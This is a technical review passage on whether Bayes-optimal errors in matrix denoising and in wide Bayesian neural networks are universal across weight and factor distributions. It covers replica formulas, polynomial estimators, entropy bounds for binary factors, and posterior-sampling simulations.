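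The lowest degrees have explicit errors. Let t = N/(λM), which is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in a single off-diagonal entry of Y. The best errors at degrees 1 and 2 are

t/(1 + t) and t(1 + t)²/((1 + t)³ + (N/M)t)

Degree 1 shrinks each entry separately, as if the entries were unrelated Gaussian numbers. Degree 2 adds the entries of Y², and thereby estimates entry (i, j) partly from products Y_il Y_lj that pass through a third index l. In the example above, t = 1/2 and the errors are:

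| Estimator | Limiting error |
|---|---|
| Best polynomial of degree 1 | 0.333 |
| Best polynomial of degree 2 | 0.257 |
| Best polynomial of degree 3 | 0.252 |
| RIE | 0.249 |

Convergence is slower at low rank. At M/N = 1/5 and moderate noise, the eigenvalues of Y split into two groups. The RIE's function is nearly flat on one group and nearly linear on the other. Low-degree polynomials fit this shape poorly, and even degree 6 leaves a visible gap.

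### Checks for other factor distributions

The polynomial method can be applied without rotational invariance. If the entries of X are independent with an arbitrary distribution, reordering the coordinates still leaves the problem unchanged. *Some observations on the ambivalent role of symmetries in Bayesian inference problems* (Semerjian, 2025) explains that permutations form a smaller group than rotations and so leave more candidate polynomials, but the number of candidates at a fixed degree still does not depend on N. Checking universality at a given degree is therefore a finite calculation. Universality holds if, as N grows, the coefficients of the additional candidates tend to zero and the remaining coefficients approach their values in the Gaussian case.

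In the 2024 paper, Semerjian did this at degree 2 for every factor distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and finite higher moments. When the factor and noise distributions are symmetric about zero, there are four candidates for an off-diagonal entry: Y_ij, (Y²)_ij, Y_ij Tr Y, and Y_ij(Y_ii + Y_jj)/2. Only the last does not rotate with the data. The optimal weights of the last candidate and the trace term tend to zero, while the other two weights and the error tend to their Gaussian values. Asymmetric distributions, such as the lopsided one, add 28 candidates, which affect only corrections of order 1/N.

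Those corrections do depend on the distribution. With N = 200, M = 100 and λ = 4, his formulas give a best degree-2 error of about 0.258 for Gaussian factors and 0.256 for ±1 factors, compared with a limit of 0.257. As in the trace of S², the fourth moment causes a small shift that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Of the sixteen degree-3 candidates for symmetric distributions, eight do not rotate with the data. Semerjian added these eight one at a time to Y, Y² and Y³, rather than solving the full problem. Seven received zero weight for every factor and noise distribution. The eighth, the entrywise cube Y_ij³, received a non-zero weight only for non-Gaussian noise. The factor distribution did not appear in the limiting error in any of these cases. Terms that are useless separately could still be useful together, though Semerjian considered this unlikely.

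For higher degrees he proposed dividing the candidates into those that rotate with the data and those that do not, then proving that the second group becomes uncorrelated with both the signal and the first group as N grows. The proof would also have to show that the limiting linear equations still have a unique solution. He left these steps open as a hard problem in combinatorics.

### What the simulations measured

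Semerjian also applied the RIE to simulated matrices with N = M, comparing Gaussian factors with sparse ones. The sparse entries are zero with probability 0.8 and ±√5 with probability 0.1 each, so they have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian entries but a fourth moment of 5. At N = 100, the errors for both already lay close to the theoretical curve, except under heavy noise. When he varied N from 100 to 300 at t = 8, the two errors approached the predicted limit at different rates, with deviations proportional to 1/N.

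These simulations show that the RIE's error is universal. They do not test whether the optimal error is, because an estimator designed for sparse factors could still beat the RIE. With well-chosen parameters, the best degree-2 polynomial had a lower error than the RIE when N was below about 40 for sparse factors, and below about 25 for Gaussian ones. This happened for a reason unrelated to the limit, because the RIE uses the infinite-size spectral law, whereas the polynomial's coefficients were exact for each N.

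### The weak and strong conjectures

Based on this evidence, Semerjian conjectured that the optimal error for Gaussian noise does not depend on the factor distribution, provided that M/N tends to a positive constant. In the weak form of the conjecture, for every fixed degree D, the best polynomial estimator has the same limiting error for all factor distributions with mean 0, variance 1 and finite moments. The strong form extends this to all estimators, which would make the RIE optimal for ±1 factors at every signal-to-noise ratio.

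The difference between them comes from the order of two limits. At any fixed matrix size N, polynomials of high enough degree D can approximate the posterior average, so letting D grow first and N second gives the true optimal error. Semerjian's calculation lets N grow first with D fixed, which excludes polynomials whose degree grows with N. The two orders can give different results. For example, N/(N + D) tends to 1 as N grows with D fixed, but to 0 as D grows with N fixed.

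For invariant signals the gap is probably harmless. The optimal estimator changes only the eigenvalues at every N, and if the function it applies to them is reasonably smooth, a polynomial of fixed degree approximates it well. With ±1 factors, an estimator could search through all 2^(NM) candidate matrices for one that fits the data, and the argument does not show that a low-degree polynomial can approximate such an estimator.

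Semerjian recognized that earlier numerical experiments seemed to conflict with the conjecture, because they had found an estimator that beat the RIE for sparse ±1 factors, though it required computation exponential in N. He suggested that the conjecture could be wrong, that the result could be an artifact of small matrices, or that the weak form could be true and the strong form false. Many theorists expect low-degree polynomials to do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, the third explanation would mean that a better estimate exists but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it. Barbier and colleagues have since disproved the strong form for discrete factors such as ±1 at high signal-to-noise ratios, but the weak form remains open.

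The two limits can differ widely in a related model, where X has a single column. The standard efficient method there is approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate using the known distribution of the entries. *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (2026) proves, under a stability condition, that no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than the matrix size n can beat it. For bounded entries and almost all signal strengths, polynomials of degree proportional to n come arbitrarily close to the optimal error. So when the algorithm falls short of the optimum, a calculation at fixed degree would not detect the gap, however large that degree.

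## With quadratically many samples, the replica formula loses the weight distribution

The simplest network with a quadratic term to learn has the activation σ(x) = x², because it has no higher terms at all.

### Quadratic activation turns learning into matrix sensing

Two matrices simplify the notation:

S = Wᵀdiag(v)W/√(kd) and Φ = (xxᵀ − I)/√d

The matrix S contains everything in the teacher that affects the output, and Φ depends only on the input. For σ(x) = x², the label becomes

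y = Tr(ΦS) + √Δ z

once the student has subtracted a constant. Each example therefore measures one linear combination of the entries of S, with noise. Recovering a matrix from such measurements is called matrix sensing. The student has αd² measurements of a matrix with about d²/2 distinct entries.

Each Φ is built from only d random numbers, so its entries are far from independent, but this hardly affects the labels. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of S, then Tr(ΦS) is the sum of s_i(z_i² − 1)/√d, where the z_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian for large d as long as a few eigenvalues do not dominate. Convergence is slower than in the linear regime. With equal readouts and γ = 1/2, the excess kurtosis of Tr(ΦS) is 60/d, which is still 0.3 at d = 200.

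Maillard and colleagues used this reduction for networks with Gaussian inner weights, where S is exactly rotationally invariant. The learning curve then follows from results on two simpler problems, estimating an unknown from random linear measurements and denoising a rotationally invariant matrix. They combined these results with non-rigorous methods from physics and only sketched a proof.

Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, gave a full proof by a different route. They first show that Gaussian matrices with the same mean and covariance can replace the matrices Φ without changing the limit. They then interpolate between matrix sensing and simpler problems, one of which is matrix denoising. For noise of variance Δ, their theorem says that the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, divided by d², tends to

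max over R₂, min over R̂₂ of: −(α/2) ln(2πe(Δ + 2(ρ − R₂))) + R̂₂(ρ − R₂)/4 − ι(R̂₂)

Here ρ is the limit of Tr(S²)/d. The overlap R₂ is the limit of Tr(SS′)/d, where S′ is the matrix of a student drawn from the posterior. The function ι(r) is the mutual information, divided by d², between S and a noisy copy √r S + Z, where Z is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. Let mmse_S(r) be the error of the best denoiser for that copy, scaled to equal 1 at r = 0. Setting the derivatives of the formula to zero gives the Bayes-optimal error ε of the network:

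ε = 2 mmse_S(R̂₂), with R̂₂ = 4α/(Δ + ε)

Together, the n labels are equivalent to one noisy copy of the whole matrix at signal-to-noise ratio R̂₂. The remaining error adds to the noise, as in the linear regression problem for smaller data sets.

These equations also reproduce the threshold that Maillard and colleagues found for perfect learning without label noise. At high signal-to-noise ratios and γ ≤ 1, mmse_S(r) is close to (2γ − γ²)/r. Substituting this with Δ = 0 gives ε = ε(γ − γ²/2)/α, so the error can shrink to zero only as α approaches γ − γ²/2.

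The theorem covers only some weight distributions, because Xu and colleagues require the probability density of S to depend only on its eigenvalues. Gaussian weights with equal readouts satisfy this, and the theorem covers them at every width ratio except γ = 1, where a technical step is missing. Weights of ±1 with equal readouts fall outside the theorem because they fix the diagonal of S. The paper uses the word universality for replacing the measurement matrices Φ, which come from the inputs, and not for replacing the distribution of the teacher's weights.

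Gaussian weights add a second symmetry. With equal readouts, multiplying W from the left by any k × k orthogonal matrix leaves S unchanged, and every such rotated W is equally likely under the Gaussian prior. For k = 100, this leaves 4,950 angles that no amount of data can determine. A student of a quadratic network with Gaussian weights can therefore learn S perfectly without learning any of the hidden units. With ±1 weights, only permutations and sign changes of the hidden units remain as symmetries. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* points out that this group is too small to affect the information at order d².

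### The replica calculation for general activations

Other activations bring in the higher Hermite terms, and the output no longer depends on a single matrix. Barbier and colleagues calculate the free entropy f for this case with the replica method. Averaging the logarithm of the normalising constant Z directly is difficult, so the method uses the identity

average of ln Z = limit, as s → 0, of (1/s) ln(average of Zˢ)

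For a whole number s, Zˢ describes s independent students that receive the same data. Averaging over the data adds the teacher as one more copy. One solves the problem for whole numbers s and then extends the answer to s = 0, a step that is not rigorous.

The examples are independent, so the average over the data splits into n identical factors. Each factor depends on the joint distribution of the s + 1 copies' outputs on the same random input. Barbier and colleagues assume that these outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, which extends the conjecture of Cui and colleagues to the larger data scale. Each factor then depends only on the outputs' variances and covariances. The teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a student drawn from the posterior, so every output has the same variance K_d and every pair has the same covariance K. The Bayes-optimal error is K_d − K.

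**The reduction to two kinds of overlap.** Let Ω_ij be the inner product, divided by d, of row i of one copy's weight matrix and row j of another's. A standard property of Hermite polynomials turns the covariance into the series

K = μ₁²R₁ + (μ₂²/2)R₂ + (μ₃²/6)R₃ + …, where R_ℓ = (1/k) Σ_ij v_i v_j Ω_ij^ℓ

For ℓ = 2 this is the same R₂ as in matrix sensing. The student learns the linear term perfectly at this data scale, so R₁ = 1. Two unrelated rows have an overlap of order 1/√d, or about 0.07 at d = 200. With k = 100 and all readouts equal to 1, the 10,000 squared overlaps average 1/200 and give R₂ = 0.5. The fourth powers give only R₄ ≈ 0.0075, which shrinks as 1/d, and the cubes mostly cancel. Many small overlaps can therefore add up at ℓ = 2, but from ℓ = 3 onwards only rows that resemble each other can contribute.

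Barbier and colleagues assume that each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit, and they number the units so that partners share an index. The choice of numbering costs nothing at leading order, since ln(100!) is about 364 while n is in the tens of thousands. Units with the same readout v should behave alike, so a single number Q(v), the typical overlap between partners, describes them all. The higher overlaps become R_ℓ = E_v[v²Q(v)^ℓ], and the whole series reduces to

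K = μ₁² + (μ₂²/2)R₂ + E_v[v²g(Q(v))], with g(q) = (μ₃²/6)q³ + (μ₄²/24)q⁴ + …

The variance K_d is μ₁² + (μ₂²/2)(1 + γv̄²) + g(1), where v̄ is the mean readout.

**The replacement of the matrix law.** The remaining task is to count the weight configurations that have given values of R₂ and Q. For Q alone this is a standard calculation, because the constraint is quadratic in the weights. It produces the function

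ψ(r) = E ln E_w exp(−rw²/2 + rw₀w + √r ξw)

where w₀ and w are independent draws from the weight distribution and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. This is the free entropy of a single weight observed at signal-to-noise ratio r, the scalar problem for which universality fails.

Fixing R₂ as well imposes a constraint of fourth order in the weights, and standard methods fail. Barbier and colleagues instead treat the copies' matrices S as the unknowns. The exact joint law of these matrices given Q is intractable, so the researchers replace it with a simpler one. In the simpler law, each copy's matrix is distributed as if its inner weights were Gaussian, and an extra factor of strength τ(Q) makes the matrices of different copies resemble each other. The researchers choose τ so that the average of Tr(SS′)/d for two copies equals its true value, E_v[v²Q(v)²] + γv̄².

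Earlier replica calculations for related problems replaced S with a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, which ignores the dependence between the entries of S. Barbier and colleagues report that keeping this dependence brings the theory closer to the simulations. The replacement law also makes the last integral solvable, because the matrices are now rotationally invariant and the HCIZ formula applies.

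**The result.** For Gaussian label noise, the free entropy per example is

f = −½ ln(2πe(Δ + K_d − K)) + R̂₂(1 + γv̄² − R₂)/(4α) + (γ/α) E_v[ψ(Q̂(v)) − Q(v)Q̂(v)/2] + [ι(τ(Q)) − ι(R̂₂ + τ(Q))]/α

The variables with hats are auxiliary signal-to-noise ratios. The solution is the point where all derivatives of f vanish or, if there are several, the one with the largest f.

### Where the weight distribution could enter

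The weight distribution can enter the replica formula in three places. The quantities K and K_d come from the inputs of the hidden units and depend only on the variance of the weights, because those inputs are close to Gaussian. The function ψ contains the weight distribution explicitly. The functions ι and τ depend on the law of S, which comes from the weights.

The explicit dependence on the weight distribution disappears at the solution Q = Q̂ = 0. For this to be a solution, the derivatives with respect to Q̂(v) and Q(v) must both vanish there. The first gives Q(v) = 2ψ′(Q̂(v)). Expanding ψ for small r shows that ψ′(0) = (E w)²/2, so this equation holds at zero exactly when the weights have mean zero. The second expresses Q̂(v) in terms of g′(Q) and the derivative of τ with respect to Q. Since g starts at cubic order and τ at quadratic order, both of these are zero at Q = 0, which gives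 Q̂ = 0.

Since ψ(0) = 0, the term containing the weight distribution is then zero. This would not hold for weights with a non-zero mean, because their rows would all share a common component and Q would equal (E w)² even without data.

The distribution also returns slowly as one moves away from zero. For every distribution with mean 0 and variance 1,

ψ(r) = r²/4 − (2 − m₃²)r³/12 + …

where m₃ is the third moment. The leading term is the same for all of them, and the fourth moment appears only at order r⁴. At r = 0.1, ψ differs between Gaussian and ±1 weights by less than one part in a hundred. At r = 1 the values are 0.153 and 0.163.

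With Q = 0, τ is also zero and the two remaining equations combine into

ε = g(1) + (μ₂²/2) mmse_S(R̂₂), with R̂₂ = αμ₂²/(Δ + ε)

Barbier and colleagues call this the universal solution. For σ(x) = x², where μ₂ = 2 and g = 0, it is identical to Xu and colleagues' theorem. For other activations, the cubic and higher terms act as noise in this phase and add the constant g(1).

### A worked example

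For the activation He₂/√2 + He₃/6 with all readouts equal to 1, the coefficients are μ₂ = √2 and μ₃ = 1, so μ₂²/2 = 1 and g(q) = q³/6. Without data, mmse_S is 1 and the error is 7/6. As the amount of data grows without limit, mmse_S tends to zero and the error on this solution tends to 1/6, the part due to the cubic term. Knowing S perfectly does not reduce this part, because many different W produce the same S.

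The values in between follow from the formula for the denoising error. In that section's notation, r is λM/N, so its example with M/N = 1/2 and λ = 4 corresponds to γ = 1/2 and r = 2, where mmse_S is 0.249. With label noise of variance 1.25, one can choose R̂₂, compute ε = 1/6 + mmse_S(R̂₂), and then find the sample rate from α = R̂₂(1.25 + ε)/2. Substituting the solution into f gives the last column.

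| Sample rate α | R̂₂ | Remaining error in the quadratic term | Error on a new input | Information per inner weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 1.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 3.13 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.06 |

The columns are the same for Gaussian, ±1 and lopsided weights, but the last column shows that they cannot be right for all three at large α. A ±1 weight has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the data cannot provide more information than that about each weight. The universal solution reaches this limit at α of about 1.66, so it must stop being correct for ±1 weights before then. In the replica formula, this happens when a solution with Q > 0 attains a larger f. The universal solution still exists beyond that point, but it no longer describes the optimal student.

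### The readout distribution survives

The formula still depends on the readout distribution, because mmse_S depends on the eigenvalues of Wᵀdiag(v)W, which change with that distribution. At γ = 1/2 and signal-to-noise ratio r = 2, the denoising error is 0.28 if the readouts are +1 and −1 with equal probability and 0.25 if they all equal 1, even though the inner weights, the rank of S and the variance of its off-diagonal entries are the same. At low r the two errors are nearly equal, since mmse_S(r) is then close to 1/(1 + r) for any readout distribution with second moment 1.

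Barbier and colleagues make the same distinction in their first paper on this model. They replace the inner weights with Gaussian ones but keep the true readout distribution in the law of S.

### Why the curve is flat for odd activations

For an odd activation, μ₂ is zero, so R̂₂ is also zero on the universal solution and the error is g(1) for every α. For the cubic activation He₃/√6, the error stays at 1, the same as without any data. For erf(x), it stays at 0.040, the variance of its nonlinear terms.

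In this phase each label still carries ½ ln(1 + g(1)/Δ) nats of information about the weights, the most that a label with this variance and noise can carry once the linear term is known. The student cannot improve its predictions with any of this information, because using the cubic term requires knowing individual hidden units. The student learns only the linear term, which depends on the weights through sums that the central limit theorem covers, so universality of the error is almost trivial here.

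### Which part is derived and which is assumed

Barbier and colleagues derived one part of universality from their formula. For any weight distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, Q = 0 is a solution. At this solution, the formula's only explicit dependence on the distribution vanishes exactly, and the other terms do not reintroduce it. Comparing values of f in the formula also determines where another solution replaces this one.

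The other part is an assumption that the functions ι and mmse_S, which describe a matrix with Gaussian inner weights, can be used whatever weights the teacher has. The justification is that once Q is fixed, the details of the distribution should not matter at leading order, "as is often the case in random matrix theory". Spectral universality makes this plausible but does not imply it. The calculation therefore relies on effective rotational invariance, and the open question about denoising with ±1 factors also applies to the network.

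The assumption is even more visible in the first paper, where Barbier and colleagues describe the low-data phase with a separate free entropy that has no term for the weight distribution. They obtained it by setting Q to zero and substituting Gaussian weights from the start. The later formula improves on this because one expression covers both phases and Q = 0 comes out as a solution, but it still relies on substituting Gaussian weights.

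For Gaussian weights, the substitution is exact at Q = 0, because τ is zero there and the replacement law equals the true law of S. The universal solution then relies only on the replica method, the Gaussian hypothesis and the claim that the higher overlaps vanish.

### Tests of the assumptions

Barbier and colleagues tested the Gaussian hypothesis directly in a network with d = 300, γ = 0.5, α = 3, Δ = 0.1 and the centred ReLU. They drew students from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. On 50,000 test inputs, averaged over ten teachers, the histograms of the teacher's outputs and of the part of the student's outputs uncorrelated with the teacher's both matched the predicted bell curves.

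They also compared the joint moment generating function of the teacher output f₀ and student output f₁, the average of exp(t₀f₀ + t₁f₁), with its Gaussian value. Over a grid of t₀ and t₁ between 0 and 1, the relative error had a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.016.

This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it bears only indirectly on universality. All the weights in the test were Gaussian. The test was probably also outside the universal phase, since the overlaps R₃, R₄ and R₅ were not zero in a run with d = 200 and otherwise the same settings. For outputs with a variance of about 0.34, the chosen range of t₀ and t₁ mostly tests the first few moments, so it gives little information about the tails.

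Another experiment, again with Gaussian weights, tests the claim that the higher overlaps vanish. With the ReLU, d = 200, α = 1 and all readouts equal to 1, the sampler started at the teacher's weights, where all the overlaps are as large as possible. As it ran, R₃, R₄ and R₅ fell to zero, R₁ stayed near 1, and R₂ settled at the predicted value. At this sample rate, even a student that starts at the teacher's weights loses the individual units and keeps only the linear term and part of S.

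For weights of ±1, the evidence comes from learning curves. Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior for the activation in the worked example, with d = 150, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 1.25, averaging over 16 teachers. They also ran GAMP-RIE, an algorithm that uses only the limiting spectrum of S. Its error follows the universal solution at all sample rates, as expected for an algorithm that ignores the weight distribution. Only the posterior samples can show whether the optimal student also follows that solution, and they report that the samples agree with the theory in both phases.

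### How exact the formula is

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact when μ₂ = 0 and give a partial proof for a special activation. When μ₂ is not zero, the matrix terms appear, and they say they can neither confirm nor rule out exactness. In the earlier *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, they wrote that they did not expect the formulas to be exact. A better treatment would need additional overlaps, at least for unequal readouts, and the resulting integrals over several coupled matrices have no known solution.

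Their doubts come from the case σ(x) = x² with Gaussian weights. The rotation of hidden units described above rules out any Q greater than zero in this case, but when they maximised f numerically for γ below about 1, the maximum appeared to be at Q > 0. The free entropy there differs from the correct one by at most about 1%, and f is very flat as a function of Q, so numerical errors in the matrix integrals, which are hard to evaluate at small γ, might explain the discrepancy. For γ above about 1, the maximum is at Q = 0, as it should be. Setting Q to zero by hand recovers the correct result at every γ.

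If the discrepancy is real, the error comes from the replacement law at non-zero Q, where matching a single moment may not be enough. The learning curve of the universal solution would be unaffected, but the predicted threshold α_sp would be less reliable. The threshold depends on comparing that solution with one at Q > 0, and because f is flat, a small error in either value can shift the crossing point a lot.

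## Matrix denoising with binary factors: simulations and an entropy proof

The universal solution for networks uses the denoising error for Gaussian weights, whatever weights the teacher has. For ±1 weights this is an assumption, and matrix denoising is the simplest setting for testing it because theorists know the error curve for Gaussian factors exactly. In 2024, Barbier and colleagues simulated the posterior for small matrices with discrete factors, compared the results with this curve, and proved that no discrete distribution can follow it at every signal-to-noise ratio.

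### How the simulations worked

The observer sees Y = √(λ/N) XXᵀ + Z and wants the posterior average of XXᵀ. For N = 40, M = 20 and ±1 entries, this is an average over 2⁸⁰⁰ candidates for X. Barbier and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain that proposes changing one entry of X at a time and accepts or rejects each change based on how well the new matrix fits Y.

Such a chain tends to get stuck at high λ, so the researchers used replica exchange, which runs many chains in parallel at different values of λ and occasionally swaps the matrices of neighbouring chains. (The replicas are copies of the simulation and are unrelated to the replica method.) A matrix stuck at high λ can move to a low λ, where it changes freely, and later return. For N = 40 and M = 20, the researchers used 261 values of λ. Each round consisted of 30 proposed changes per entry at every λ, followed by swaps.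 They discarded the first 10,000 rounds and measured over the next 40,000. This took about 3 × 10¹¹ proposed changes in total for each of 32 random instances.

The same runs gave the mutual information, which requires the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant. A chain cannot measure this constant directly, but it can measure the ratio between the constants at two nearby values of λ. Summing the logarithms of these ratios from λ = 0 upwards gives the logarithm of the constant.

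Barbier and colleagues started these chains at the true X, except in the experiment their paper lists as N = 40 and M = 20. An observer would not know the true X, but the aim was to measure the optimal error. At high λ, a chain started at random would almost never find the true matrix, whereas a chain started there can easily leave by swapping down to low λ. If the runs were too short for that, the results would be biased towards the true signal, and universality would seem to end at too low a λ.

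### Agreement at low signal, then a sharp drop

The main runs used a rank ratio of 1/2, sizes N = 10, 20 and 40, and both the ±1 and the lopsided distributions. At low λ, the mutual information per entry follows the exact Gaussian curve for both distributions, and the agreement improves as N grows. At N = 40, the optimal error for ±1 factors is almost equal to the RIE's error on matrices of the same size.

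The error for ±1 factors begins to fall below the Gaussian curve at λ of about 6.5. It then drops steeply, and more sharply at N = 40 than at N = 20 or N = 10. The lopsided distribution shows the same pattern even more clearly. Since the error is four times the slope of the information curve, the information flattens at the same point. Barbier and colleagues interpret this as a first-order transition, in which the error jumps at a threshold λ_c in the limit of large matrices. The error decreases as a power of λ below λ_c and exponentially above it.

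The RIE has the same limiting error for every factor distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the optimal error for ±1 factors is never larger than for Gaussian factors. The gap between the two information curves therefore never narrows as λ increases. Once the curves separate, they cannot meet again, so the universal phase has a well-defined end at λ_c.

For ±1 factors, the diagonal of XXᵀ is fixed, which breaks rotational invariance, but this has little effect on the information per entry of X when N is large. Barbier and colleagues proved that deleting the diagonal of Y changes this quantity only by an amount of order 1/N, for any factor distribution they consider. This is because each of the N diagonal entries carries a bounded amount of information, and X has MN entries.

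### Random starts only equal the RIE

A separate experiment asked whether a sampler could beat the RIE without knowing the answer in advance. It used ±1 factors with N = 40 and M = 28, a rank ratio of 0.7, and no swaps between values of λ. Barbier and colleagues compared three procedures on 36 random instances:

| Procedure | Error above λ ≈ 7.5 |
|---|---|
| One chain from a random start | Worse than the RIE |
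| Average over 32 chains from different random starts | Equal to the RIE |
| One chain started at the true X | Better than the RIE |

At lower λ all three gave the same error. For λ above 7, chains from random starts typically froze after about 100 of the 50,000 rounds in a single long run. A frozen chain stays in one configuration instead of averaging over many, which increases its error. Averaging over 32 frozen chains removed this excess error, as expected if the frozen configurations scatter around the RIE's estimate. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the state described by the RIE breaks up into many separate states in this way.

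The third procedure shows that a better estimate exists and that a chain started there stays there. It does not show that this state dominates the posterior, because a chain can stay for a long time in a state with little probability. The information curves, computed with replica exchange, are better evidence on that point.

Barbier and colleagues conclude that the region above the threshold is a hard phase, where the data contain enough information to beat the RIE but no known efficient algorithm can do so. They say the problem stays hard even at very large λ. This fits the weak form of Semerjian's conjecture, which concerns only polynomials of fixed degree. But they tested only one kind of algorithm, a sampler that changes one entry at a time, and left message-passing algorithms for later work.

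### Why universality must fail for discrete factors

At N = 40, a departure from the Gaussian curve might still be an artifact of small matrices. The proof rules this out.

The mutual information between XXᵀ and Y equals the entropy of XXᵀ minus the entropy that remains after seeing Y. For discrete factors neither entropy can be negative, so the information is at most the entropy of XXᵀ. That in turn is at most the entropy of X, because X determines XXᵀ. Since the entries are independent, the information per entry of X can never exceed the entropy H of a single entry:

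- for ±1 entries, H = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats
- for the lopsided distribution, H = ¼ ln 4 + ¾ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.562 nats

With Gaussian factors, the information per entry has no such limit. For M ≤ N and large λ, the optimal error is close to (2 − M/N)/λ, so by the I-MMSE relation the information grows like ¼(2 − M/N) ln λ. The information curves for binary and Gaussian factors must therefore separate by the λ at which the Gaussian curve reaches H. At a rank ratio of 1/2, this λ is about 9.2 for ±1 factors and a little below 6 for the lopsided distribution.

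The same argument can be made in terms of errors. The area under the optimal error curve, from λ = 0 to infinity, is four times the total information, so for ±1 factors it is at most 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77. The area under the RIE's error curve is infinite, so the RIE must be suboptimal at some values of λ. This disproves the strong form of the conjecture for discrete factors at every rank ratio.

The proof gives only an upper limit on λ_c, so the curves could in principle separate well before the crossing.

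This is consistent with spectral universality, which concerns only the eigenvalues. At high λ, the noise is weak enough for the observer to distinguish products of ±1 factors from other matrices with the same spectrum.

### The entropy of small matrices

In the simulations the information levelled off below ln 2, at 0.583 nats per entry for N = 20 and M = 10. Barbier and colleagues traced the gap to the symmetries of XXᵀ. Reordering the columns of X, or reversing the sign of any column, leaves XXᵀ unchanged. There are 2ᴹM! such changes, so even someone who observes XXᵀ without noise cannot tell the resulting versions of X apart. The entropy of XXᵀ is therefore lower than the entropy of X by ln(2ᴹM!), apart from a very small correction for matrices with two identical columns.

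For M = 10, 2ᴹM! is about 3.7 × 10⁹, and its logarithm is 22.04. Dividing by the 200 entries gives 0.110, and adding the measured 0.583 gives 0.693, which is ln 2.

The correction shrinks slowly. These are its values for the sizes in the simulations:

| N | M | Entries of X | ln(2ᴹM!)/(MN) | Highest possible information per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.165 | 0.528 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.110 | 0.583 |
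| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.070 | 0.623 |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 0.053 | 0.640 |

At this rank ratio, the correction is roughly ln(N/e)/N. Reducing it to 0.01 would require N to be about 530, which means about 140,000 binary entries. For the lopsided distribution, reversing the sign of a column changes its probability, so only the M! reorderings of the columns contribute to the correction.

### The same bound for networks

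Barbier and colleagues point out that the entropy argument applies beyond denoising, to any problem in which the unknown is discrete and the corresponding Gaussian problem has unbounded information. In a network, the number of examples plays the role of λ. For the same reason, the universal solution in the earlier worked example had to fail for ±1 weights by the time α reached about 1.66.

For an odd activation, one can work out the bound by hand from the ½ ln(1 + g(1)/Δ) nats that each label carries on the universal solution. Take the cubic activation He₃/√6, for which g(1) = 1, with noise variance Δ = 1.25 and width ratio γ = 1/2. Each label then carries 0.294 nats. There are αd² labels and d²/2 weights, and each weight can absorb at most 0.693 nats, so universality must end before

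α = 0.5 × 0.693/0.294 ≈ 1.18

By that point the labels contain enough information to identify every weight, but the student's error on the universal solution is still the same as without data.

### Recovering X itself

Above the threshold, the posterior contains information about the individual columns of X as well as about XXᵀ. Barbier and colleagues call this the factorisation phase, and they call the universal phase below the threshold the denoising phase. To distinguish the two phases, they computed the overlap matrix Xᵀx/N, where x is a posterior sample. Its entry in row a and column b measures how closely column b of the sample resembles column a of the true X. Because the order and signs of the columns are arbitrary, they first matched each true column with the most similar remaining sample column.

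In a run with N = 60, M = 30 and ±1 factors, the overlaps between sample and true columns at low λ were all of order 1/√N. Each sample column resembled most of the true columns slightly more than expected by chance. These small overlaps reduce the error because there are M² of them, just as many small overlaps between hidden units add up to R₂ in a network. At λ = 7.96, each sample column nearly coincided with one true column, and its overlaps with the others were no larger than those between unrelated columns.

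The matching procedure creates a spurious signal, because the best of 30 random overlaps is always larger than average. Barbier and colleagues estimated this effect by treating the overlaps as independent Gaussian variables with the observed variance. In a test on a single random instance, the average squared overlap of matched columns stayed within two standard deviations of that estimate below the transition and differed from it by more than five above the transition. Since the spurious part vanishes as ln(M)/N, they expect the columns to be unrecoverable in the denoising phase for large matrices.

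They also allowed an arbitrary rotation of the sample's columns, chosen to best fit the true X. The overlap was then of order one even in the denoising phase, and it increased with λ. Some overlap would appear even at λ = 0, because a rotation can partly align two random sets of 30 directions in 60 dimensions. The growth with λ suggests that the data determine X up to an unknown rotation of its columns. For Gaussian factors that ambiguity is exact at every λ, as it is for the hidden units of a quadratic network. For ±1 factors, rotating the columns usually produces entries other than ±1, but at low λ the data are too noisy for this to matter. Barbier and colleagues believe that this effective rotational invariance is the source of universality.

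### A mean-field theory for the factorisation phase

The Gaussian formula does not apply above the threshold, so the researchers developed another theory for that phase. They first set aside one row of X and ask how well the data determine it. The corresponding row of Y contains noisy inner products of this row with all the others. Finding the row is therefore a linear regression with M unknowns and N − 1 measurements, except that the other rows, which serve as inputs, are uncertain.

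Up to this point the calculation is exact. The approximation is to replace everything known about the other rows by an independent noisy observation of each of their entries, with signal-to-noise ratio r. All rows are statistically alike, so the row set aside must end up exactly as well known as the others, and this condition fixes r. For ±1 factors the equations are

q = E tanh(r + √r ξ), r = λq/(1 + (M/N)λ(1 − q²))

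where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable and q is the overlap between matched columns. The predicted error is

(1 − q²)/(1 + (M/N)λ(1 − q²))

When M/N tends to zero, these equations become the known exact formula for a matrix X with a single column.

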